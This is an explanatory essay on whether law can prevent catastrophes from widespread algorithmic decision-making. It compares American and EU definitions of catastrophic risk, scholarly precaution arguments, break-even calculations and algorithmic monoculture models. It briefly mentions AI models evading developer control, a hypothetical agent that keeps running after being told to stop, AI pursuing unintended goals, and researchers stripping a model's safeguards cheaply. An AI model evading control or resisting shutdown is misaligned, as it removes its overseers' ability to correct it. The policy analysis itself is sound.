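# Catastrophic risk from widespread algorithmic decision-making, and whether the law can prevent it

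## What algorithmic decision-making is, and what counts as a catastrophe

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make a decision, or to produce an output that people normally follow without making their own decision. The software can be as simple as a welfare office's program that compares two columns of income data and sends out a demand wherever they differ. Other examples are a bank's statistical formula for scoring loan applicants, a grid operator's program that chooses which power stations run in the next hour, and a shop's AI agent that answers customers and pays their refunds. Most research concerns harm to individuals, such as a wrongly refused loan or a biased score. But some legal scholars and computer scientists argue that the spread of such systems through finance, government, infrastructure and business, and not only the power of any one system, could produce catastrophes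 that markets will not prevent. Whether the law can prevent them depends partly on how lawmakers define a catastrophe, and the definitions American legislatures have adopted cover much less than this argument does.

### Deciding, recommending and acting

In the simplest case, software makes the decision alone. For example, a fraud filter declines a card payment in a fraction of a second, and no person reviews the decision unless the customer complains.

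More often, the software only recommends a decision. A caseworker reads a risk score and signs the form, and the decision is formally the caseworker's. If the caseworker follows the score nearly every time, whether from trust or lack of time, the score determines the outcome, so the definition above covers such cases. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union likewise held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender then "draws strongly". Measuring how strongly staff draw on a score requires a record of how often they depart from it, which an organisation's written procedures don't provide.

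An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps, such as searching, writing code, placing orders and sending messages. Its designers do not specify each step in advance, and a person may approve the goal without ever seeing the steps. An agent's errors also take effect at once, since an order has usually gone out before anyone reads the log.

### What it means for such systems to spread

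The word "spread" has several meanings here, and they point to different dangers.

The spread of algorithmic decision-making usually means that software makes a larger share of decisions. The closest official statistics measure the share of firms that use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. That is fast growth, but it is an imperfect measure of automated decisions because it includes firms that use AI only to draft advertisements and leaves out lenders that rely on a twenty-year-old scoring formula.

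It can also mean that more organisations rely on the same system. Ten banks that all rent the same credit model have automated as much as ten banks that each build their own, but they can all make the same mistake at once. Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 88% of enterprises' use of language models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so the split between the companies deserves some caution. The concentration is less doubtful, though two customers of one supplier may use its model for unrelated work.

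Lastly, people may give up authority over decisions that software already helps to make. A bank could stop requiring an employee to approve the results without changing its software or the number of automated decisions. Anthropic (2025) found in its September *Economic Index* report that the share of conversations in which users handed its Claude model a whole task, with little further exchange, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. These figures cover one product's users, largely in writing and programming, so they are weak evidence about tax offices or hospitals, for which comparable figures are scarce.

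### Who is responsible, and the basic legal tools

A developer is an organisation that builds a system or model. A deployer is an organisation that uses one in its own decisions or services. A hospital that buys a triage program is a deployer, and a company that builds a model and runs its own help desk on it is both. Some American statutes use "deploy" differently. Under California's, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so the developer deploys the triage program by supplying it to the hospital, and the hospital's own use does not count as deployment.

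Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators sought this kind of duty of care for AI firms in September 2026. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Rules before deployment are legal requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, audit, licensing or approval.

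### The American definitions

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and other American lawmakers have largely copied its wording. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a risk is "catastrophic" when it is foreseeable and material, and when a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, would contribute materially to harm above a set size. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage and loss of property together exceed $1 billion. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

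- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The statute excludes information publicly available elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis restates the threshold and the single-incident condition in the same terms.

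An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at harm to more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators then lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". The enacted law therefore covers smaller disasters, but probably fewer drawn-out ones.

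New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's threshold, single-incident requirement and listed causes almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, also finds the two definitions the same. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office may recommend changes to any part of its state's law, starting in 2028.

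In Congress, the single-incident condition has been dropped and then restored. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credited it with a precise definition of catastrophic risk. The draft keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and a similar list of causes, but omits "single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* highlights that omission in its comparison with the texts from California, New York and Illinois. The draft also requires no link to a developer's conduct, only that the harm would result from a frontier model doing one of the listed things.

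*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) recounts how the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions returned in July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which restores the requirements of a single incident and a contribution by the developer, and adds cyber weapons to the list. The bill also provides that "property" does not include the loss of value of equity, which is a large exception for finance. If trading programs reduced the total value of shares by a trillion dollars, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. California's law has no such exception and covers intangible property, but a court would still have to decide whether a lower share price is "damage to, or loss of" property.

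The bill's wording may change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 Trahan was reworking the bill and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. The numbers look more settled than the rest of the wording. The draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress also uses 50 people or $1 billion, and it limits the causes to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

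### The European and the scholarly definitions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, with a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may result from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products and services that other firms build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, mention disruptions of critical sectors and a chain reaction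 that affects a whole city or field of activity.

This definition counts reach as a source of risk in itself, which no American text does. In practice, European regulators also have a shorter list. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

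Scholars of global catastrophic risk use much higher thresholds than California does. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, applies the term loosely to risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. It suggests that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would, and it leaves the range between them undecided. The higher figures are about 200,000 times California's threshold for deaths and 10,000 times its threshold for damage.

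| Definition | Size of harm | Single incident? | Listed causes? | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1bn in property | Yes | Yes | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Same | No | Yes | Same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Same, without lost equity value | Yes | Yes, with cyber weapons | Same |
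| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | "Significant impact", no number | No | No closed list | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Global catastrophic risk (Bostrom and Ćirković) | Clearly met at 10 million deaths or $10tn | No | No | Any cause, technological or natural |

### Three cases

Suppose that a power failure during a heatwave kills 60 people. That is enough deaths for every American definition, and a blackout is a single incident on any ordinary reading, so whether the definitions apply depends on the cause. If a conventional forecasting program underestimated demand, none of them applies, because no frontier model was involved. They also do not apply if the grid operator had put an agent built on a frontier model in charge of the power stations and the agent's plan was wrong. The agent attacked nothing and stayed under its operator's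 control. The deaths were accidental, and the listed crimes include murder but not manslaughter or criminal negligence. The same 60 deaths would fit only if the agent had, for example, broken into another network without supervision or kept running after being told to stop.

The European definition can cover the mistaken agent because it doesn't require a crime or an escape. It doesn't cover the forecasting program, which is not a general-purpose model, although the AI Act has separate rules for AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. Sixty deaths are far too few to count as a catastrophe on Bostrom and Ćirković's scale.

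The debt scheme fails for other reasons. Suppose a government program like Australia's Robodebt issued unlawful debts to 400,000 people. At $1,500 each, the total would be $600 million, which is below the threshold. At $2,600 each, it would be $1.04 billion, which is above it. But the losses can be added together only if they arise from a single incident. A lawyer for the victims could argue that one faulty rule is one incident, however many debts it produced. The other side would point out that California's legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the text. Reading the condition to exclude such a scheme therefore seems better.

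The June draft has no such condition, but it would not cover the scheme either. A program that averages incomes is far from being a frontier model, and an official who demands money in the mistaken belief that it is due does not commit theft. The phrase "single incident" would affect the outcome only in a narrower case, such as an unsupervised frontier-model agent that commits theft by false pretense by inventing debts and collecting them from thousands of people. A court could add up the losses under the June draft, but under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act it would have to find that the thousands of small frauds were one incident. For the kind of harm that automated administration has actually caused, the list of causes and the computing threshold are greater obstacles. The European definition has no list of causes, but it also excludes the scheme because no general-purpose model is involved.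 No scholar of global catastrophe would count the scheme as one either.

In the last case, an agency's officials overrule its software less and less over fifteen years, until they no longer have the staff, records or skill to do so. The American definitions don't cover this decline, because it involves no deaths, lost property or datable incident. No model has evaded control either, since the officials gave it up. The European phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to include such a decline if general-purpose models caused it. Bostrom and Ćirković's approach could also include it if it were global and its results were grave enough; their volume has a chapter on totalitarianism.

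One American bill comes closer. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the term covers serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, as well as weapons and loss of control. But the bill applies only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an agency can lose the ability to overrule a far simpler program.

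## The argument that wide use creates catastrophic risk, and how much precaution it justifies

Two law review articles from 2024 make the case that wide use is itself a source of catastrophe. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt argues that the companies building AI have little reason to prevent large, diffuse harms to society. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin go further and want AI systems to need government approval before anyone builds or releases them. Both articles concern AI, though much of their reasoning also applies to simpler software.

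### The argument in five steps

Neither article numbers its premises, but together they support this argument:

1. Consequential decisions are moving from people to software.
2. At scale, failures can combine instead of cancelling out.
3. Developers and deployers do not bear most of the resulting loss.
4. The harm can spread faster than institutions correct it.
5. So catastrophe is more likely than it would be if those organisations paid for the losses they cause, and markets alone will not bring the chance down.

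The conclusion is only a comparison, so it can be true even if the chance of catastrophe is tiny. A legislature therefore can't determine from it how much to spend on prevention, which is a harder question.

### How well the premises hold

Arbel and colleagues document that companies and public agencies already use algorithmic predictions in decisions about employment, insurance, health, immigration, education and prison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that advanced AI will take over such decisions quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their work around it. They expect the same of AI, especially in safety-critical work, where organisations have good reason to hold back systems they can't fully test. They also note that most software that now makes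 predictions about people uses simple statistical methods that are decades old.

That last observation also supports the other side. If old formulas already decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment, consequential decisions have moved to software without advanced AI. Slow adoption would still give institutions more time to notice and correct mistakes.

The argument's central claim is that failures combine. Kolt points out that one general-purpose model can underlie many products, so a fault in the model affects all of them. Small effects can also add up. He cites an example from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which a political advertising system makes each person very slightly less willing to vote. No single voter suffers a harm that a court would recognise, but the system could change the result of an election.

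People also make mistakes, often more than software does. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes in health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of comparison. Anyone who opposes automation because software makes mistakes has to explain why the public should prefer human judgment when it is less accurate on average.

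The best answer is that software can make fewer mistakes than people over a year and still do much more harm on a single day, because its mistakes can happen all at once. A loan officer who misjudges self-employed applicants affects one branch, while a formula with the same fault rejects them at every branch on the same day. Arbel and colleagues take roughly this position on bias. They claim only that AI systems operate on a scale that individual people don't, not that algorithms are more biased than people. Studies like Grove's measure average accuracy, so they neither support nor refute this point.

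Kolt gives the example of an engineer who uses an AI tool to write computer code that turns out to have a security flaw. The customers who buy the finished software suffer most, though they have never heard of the tool. They may struggle to prove that the tool's developer caused their loss, since the engineer should have checked the code. Each customer may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, while their combined losses may exceed what the developer could pay. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, as the cost of carbon emissions does, an externality. Demand from buyers of the tool will not necessarily fix the problem. Engineers often can't judge how secure the code is, so they won't pay more for a safer tool, and developers may not know how to make one.

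Markets punish some carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the firms with poor safety records did badly. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road. Kolt himself notes that the leading AI companies employ safety teams. Deployers can lose money too, since a grid operator can't sell electricity during a blackout it causes. But a car crash is visible, harms few people and has an obvious culprit. Markets discipline firms least when the harm is delayed, when several firms contributed to it, or when it is so large that the responsible firm would go bankrupt before paying for all of it. Catastrophes caused by wide use are likely to have at least one of these features.

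Kolt's argument about the speed of correction relies on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody can foresee its bad effects. By the time they are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Arbel and colleagues add that AI models are easy to copy. Meta's Llama 2 model is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which a home internet connection can download in a little over an hour, and nobody can recall it from every computer that holds a copy. In one experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train.

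Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in institutions. Courts, regulators, insurers and professional bodies have adapted to earlier technologies, and they would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb failures than restrict who may have AI. The record is mixed. Australia's institutions did stop the Robodebt scheme, but only after about four years. A failure in automated trading can be over before a regulator can respond. A gradual change in who makes decisions might leave decades for correction and still go uncorrected, because action never seems urgent. So the premise about speed is true of some harms and not others, and a safeguard that works against a slow harm may be useless against a fast one.

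### Foreseen risks and "black swans"

Kolt takes the term "black swan" in his title from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk. Taleb uses it for an event with three features: nothing in past experience convincingly points to it, its effects are extreme, and people explain it afterwards in ways that make it look predictable. Kolt's examples from other fields are the financial crisis of 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

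The "black swan" label fits badly, because scholars can hardly list crop failures, attacks on infrastructure and manipulated elections as possible results of AI and then call them unforeseeable. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb himself objected to calling the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan. Kolt could reply that the kind of event is foreseeable, but its time, place and mechanism are not. Epidemiologists, for example, expected a pandemic but didn't know when it would start or which virus would cause it.

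Whether a failure is foreseeable affects how regulators can guard against it. They can require companies to test for a failure that someone has described, but not for one that nobody has imagined. For that they need general protections, such as spare capacity and a way to switch systems off. The law may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. California's SB 53 covers only "foreseeable" risks, so a true black swan would fall outside the statute. If most of the risks Kolt describes are foreseeable, lawmakers who accept his argument would therefore find them easier to regulate.

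### Kolt's five principles, and the stricter alternative

Kolt calls his proposal "algorithmic preparedness", by analogy with preparing for pandemics. It consists of five principles for lawmakers and not a draft law:

1. **Anticipation.** Regulators should try to foresee and reduce large-scale harm to society. They need current information for this, which they could get by measuring the most advanced systems themselves, by requiring companies to disclose their own findings, or by protecting and paying whistleblowers.
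2. **Diversification.** Governments should use several unrelated methods, so that one failure doesn't disable the rest. Rules could apply to chip makers, developers and deployers, and more than one regulator could enforce them.
3. **Scalability.** Regulation should still work when there are many more systems doing more complex tasks. Kolt doubts that human oversight meets this test, and he wants governments to invest in automated auditing.
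4. **Experimentation.** Regulators should test their own rules. They could offer rewards to people who find flaws in AI systems, vary the rewards at random to see which work best, and plant some flaws deliberately to see whether anyone finds them.
5. **Recalibrating risk.** When regulators compare the costs and benefits of a rule, they should give more weight to the worst outcomes.

These principles can conflict. Automated auditing scales well, but if the auditors use the same models as the systems they audit, they may miss the same faults, which would make protection less diverse. Experiments are also limited, because a regulator can learn which reporting rule works best from a hundred small fraud cases but can't run a trial with catastrophes.

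Arbel and colleagues share much of this programme, including the use of many regulatory methods. They differ from Kolt mainly in how early and how firmly they want the state to act. Kolt offers no firm rules and expects governments to find good ones by trial. Arbel and colleagues want regulators to oversee the design, training and testing of AI systems as well as their release, because they think many of the dangers come from the technology itself rather than from particular uses. They also give much more space to the possibility that an AI system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend, which could end in human extinction. Kolt is mainly concerned with damage to infrastructure, public debate and political institutions.

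Extinction would justify far stronger measures than a billion-dollar loss would, but wide use alone does not make extinction plausible. Its plausibility also depends on how capable AI will become and whether people can control it. A legislator could accept all five steps of the argument as it applies to credit scoring and power grids and still oppose requiring a licence for every large training run.

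### Cost-benefit analysis and its rivals

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a regulator multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results, first without the proposed rule and then with it. If the rule reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, the regulator should adopt it. This method requires probabilities. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Both Kolt and Arbel et al. classify the largest dangers of AI as uncertainty.

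Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, thought that cost-benefit analysis could still work despite this difficulty. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he dismissed the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", as too vague to guide anyone, but concluded that governments should seriously consider spending more to prevent catastrophes. One of his methods is to divide what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is roughly how likely the government must think the disaster is. If that probability is implausibly low, the government is probably spending too little.

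Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who led the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has tried to make precaution defensible by limiting it to extreme cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007) argues that people often neglect the expected cost of very unlikely disasters, and that politicians often put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only after they have left office. Under the modest form of his principle, regulators therefore only have to take the expected loss seriously. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. The strongest form applies when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic. Sunstein thinks it can then make sense to follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

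A made-up example shows how demanding maximin is. Suppose free use of a technology would gain $5 trillion if things go well and lose $1 trillion if they go badly. Strict rules would reduce the gain to $3 trillion and the loss to $200 billion. A regulator who followed maximin would compare only the two losses and choose the strict rules, whether the chance of the bad outcome was one in two or one in a million. A regulator who maximized expected value would allow free use unless that chance exceeded about 71%.

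Kolt reports that Sunstein considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy, but Arbel and colleagues describe AI as precisely the kind of technology that calls for it. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, but Rawls thought the rule reasonable only under three conditions. The people choosing must have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. Extinction satisfies the last condition, but a loss of $1 trillion, about 1% of what the world produces in a year, does not, and the harms in the American statutes are a thousand times smaller still. The condition about gains is also hard to satisfy, because the benefits that Arbel and colleagues list include earlier diagnosis of disease and better prediction of natural disasters, which some people's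 lives depend on.

Arbel and colleagues have several answers. Many benefits bring harms with them. If AI increases wealth by replacing workers, for example, it also increases inequality. Regulation isn't a ban, and governments could relax it in an emergency. And a society that goes slowly can speed up later, but it can't recover from destroying itself. This last answer is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on any estimate of probability. Yet delay also does irreversible harm, and strict rules may cause catastrophes of their own. Kolt mentions that some pandemic lockdowns harmed health by reducing access to medical care, and warns that heavy restrictions on AI could hold back tools that make it safer. Uncertainty about both benefits and harms favours caution only if the worst harm from AI would be larger, or harder to reverse, than the worst result of caution.

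The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that extreme losses can dominate a calculation of expected harm. Suppose that a $1 billion loss has a yearly chance of 1 in 10, and that each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely. The $1 billion loss then adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. The $10 billion loss adds $200 million, the $100 billion loss adds $400 million, and the $1 trillion loss adds $800 million. The rarest losses add the most, and the total keeps growing as long as the analyst includes larger ones. Statisticians call this pattern a fat tail. Weitzman showed that people who have little data about extreme events and strongly dislike large losses may have to assume a tail so fat that the expected harm is infinite.

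William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result depends on special assumptions about the tail and about people's dislike of loss. The same reasoning would also justify unlimited spending on asteroids, pandemics and AI, and a society cannot spend without limit on every risk. Weitzman's argument therefore holds only as a warning about method. When an analyst reports the expected loss from a catastrophic technology, the answer may depend less on the evidence than on the largest loss the analyst chose to include.

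### A break-even case

Even when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, a regulator can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a rule. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. If the chance without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of $500 billion times *p* each year. That exceeds the rule's cost when *p* is above 0.004, or 1 in 250, which is equivalent to a chance of about one in ten over 25 years.

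The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Yearly chance above which the rule pays |
|---|---|
| Costs $2bn, halves the chance of a $1tn loss | 1 in 250 |
| Same, but costs $200m | 1 in 2,500 |
| Same as the first, but the loss is $10tn | 1 in 2,500 |
| Same as the first, but removes only a tenth of the chance | 1 in 50 |
| Same as the first, but costs $20bn, including lost innovation | 1 in 25 |

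How well the rule would work is as uncertain as the danger. No one has measured how much an audit or a licence reduces the chance of a trillion-dollar loss, and the assumption that the rule halves it only makes the arithmetic easy.

History is almost no help in estimating *p*. Even if the yearly chance of such a loss had stayed constant, it would take nearly 750 years without one to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the chance was below 1 in 250. Twenty such years would show only that it was below about 14%. And the chance hasn't stayed constant, because both the software and its uses have changed. It also isn't clear how many such losses have occurred. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares, but most of the value returned the same afternoon, so an analyst could count the crash as one such loss or none.

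Surveys of experts are no better for this purpose. Arbel and colleagues cite several and rightly warn against relying on any one of them. In one, most of the engineers who answered put the chance of an AI calamity above 25%, but the question defined neither the calamity nor the period. Arbel and colleagues also report that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. The median answer in that survey was 5% to one question about extremely bad outcomes and 10% to another that asked specifically about a loss of human control. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted took part.

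Even if the 5% figure were right, whether the rule breaks even would depend on the period over which the risk is spread. Spread evenly over ten years, 5% is a yearly chance of about 1 in 195, which is high enough to justify the rule's cost. The yearly chance falls to about 1 in 390 over twenty years and about 1 in 1,950 over a century, both too low to justify it. The survey also asked about outcomes as bad as extinction, whereas a trillion-dollar loss is a much smaller disaster and presumably more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of this kind have no sound basis and that governments shouldn't build policy on them. Arbel and colleagues favor precaution but say they don't consider a large-scale AI calamity likely.

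Some rules are easier to justify than others despite this ignorance. A reporting duty that costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss by a relative 1% is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 500. It may also reveal near misses, which would improve estimates of the danger. Sunstein has argued that regulators facing an irreversible loss should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, and this reasoning favors cheap rules that produce information. Justifying a general halt to a useful technology would require a far higher probability than anyone can now defend, or a worst outcome much graver than a trillion-dollar loss. The five-step argument thus supports inexpensive precautions on modest evidence, but expensive ones require further claims about extinction or probability.

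### What the language of risk leaves out

All these calculations treat harm as a quantity spread over a population. This approach has consequences that are easy to miss, and Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers have adopted it too easily. Kaminski distinguishes harm, which the law normally recognises once a particular person has suffered it, from risk, a possible future harm that officials estimate across a group.

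One problem is that putting numbers on some harms draws attention away from whatever isn't measured. The break-even case includes a loss of $1 trillion, but it doesn't show who loses the money, whether they could afford it, or whether the software also humiliated them. In such a calculation, a large benefit to the public can outweigh a terrible harm to a few people. Risk analysts have also often based their assessments on an average person, in practice usually a white man, and so have overlooked people whom the same system harms more. Choices about whose losses count are political, but they can be presented to the public as technical findings. Risk assessment also doesn't compensate victims, as a successful lawsuit does.

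Kaminski also argues that in risk regulation, officials usually assume an organisation will use the technology. They ask how to make a system safe enough, and seldom ask whether the organisation should use it at all. Of the laws and proposals she compared in Europe and the United States, only a few would ban any particular use of AI, and none would create a true licensing system.

Her criticism is weaker against catastrophe than against everyday harm. Compensating households one at a time can't prevent a national blackout, so someone has to consider the population as a whole. Kaminski accepts that risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI if lawmakers correct for its blind spots. But she is right that the method works best on harms that are easy to count, and some of the gravest possible results of wide use are hard to count. If an agency slowly loses the staff and skill to overrule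 its software, an analyst may have no dollar figure for that loss to use in a break-even calculation. Leaving it out in effect values it at zero, which makes any rule to prevent it look like a waste of money.

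## Correlated failure when many organisations rely on the same system

Correlated failure occurs when many decisions go wrong together because they share a cause, such as a fault in a program that all the organisations use. It is easier to measure than an agency's gradual loss of skill. It differs from a chain reaction, as in some market crashes, where one system's output causes another system to fail and breaking the connection between them can stop the damage. If a thousand hospitals have installed the same faulty program, disconnecting them from one another does not help, because each already has the fault.

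Suppose 1,000 organisations each run their own system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others. About 10 organisations fail in an average month, and a month with 100 failures is practically impossible. Now suppose they all adopt one system with only a 0.5% chance of failing in a given month. The average falls to 5 failures a month, but in nearly every month none of them fail, and in the rest all 1,000 fail together. The chance of this happening at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or about 45%.

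Whether switching to the shared system was a mistake depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If 1,000 simultaneous failures do exactly 1,000 times the harm of one, the shared system is better, because it halves the expected harm. But when one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, which they can't do if every hospital's computers fail at once. In cases like this the shared system may be much worse for the public. Each organisation still has a good reason to adopt it, since its own risk falls by half.

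### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as designed. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value to an employer, which the firms can't observe. Each firm has its own evaluator, who ranks the candidates with some errors, and the two evaluators' errors are independent. Either firm can instead use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. Welfare is the total value of the two people they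 hire.

The result requires two further conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first on either list must be better on average than the one ranked second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof begins with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If the first firm to hire uses it, the second does better with its own evaluator, who may have a different first choice. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with either method. If both firms use the algorithm at that level, welfare equals the sum of two amounts: what a firm gets by hiring first with its own evaluator, and what it gets by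 hiring second with its own evaluator after a rival that used the algorithm. If both firms used evaluators instead, the first amount would be the same and the second would be larger, because the rival would choose less well, so total welfare would be higher. A very slight further improvement makes the algorithm each firm's better choice whatever its rival does, but welfare is still lower than if both used evaluators.

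Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 2, the evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time. With a factor of 2.17, the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

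| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Yet both firms do worse when both use it (6.18) than when neither does (6.21). Total welfare is highest when only one firm uses the algorithm, so the benefit comes from the firms judging independently, not from human judgment as such.

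The loss is small here and in most of the paper's examples. In one, welfare is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the best possible arrangement yields at most twice the welfare that firms reach when each chooses its own source of advice. This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The limit on the loss rises as sources depart further from the second condition, and disappears if that condition is dropped. A hiring program that ranks everyone with a foreign degree last, whatever their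 ability, could violate it. The theorem is therefore reassuring about random errors, but much less so about a serious fault that every user shares.

Raghavan himself now thinks critics have exaggerated the danger. Hedden and Raghavan point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one, however many algorithms employers use. They also propose combining many algorithms into one that averages their estimates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the combined algorithm hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that welfare can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of simply following it.

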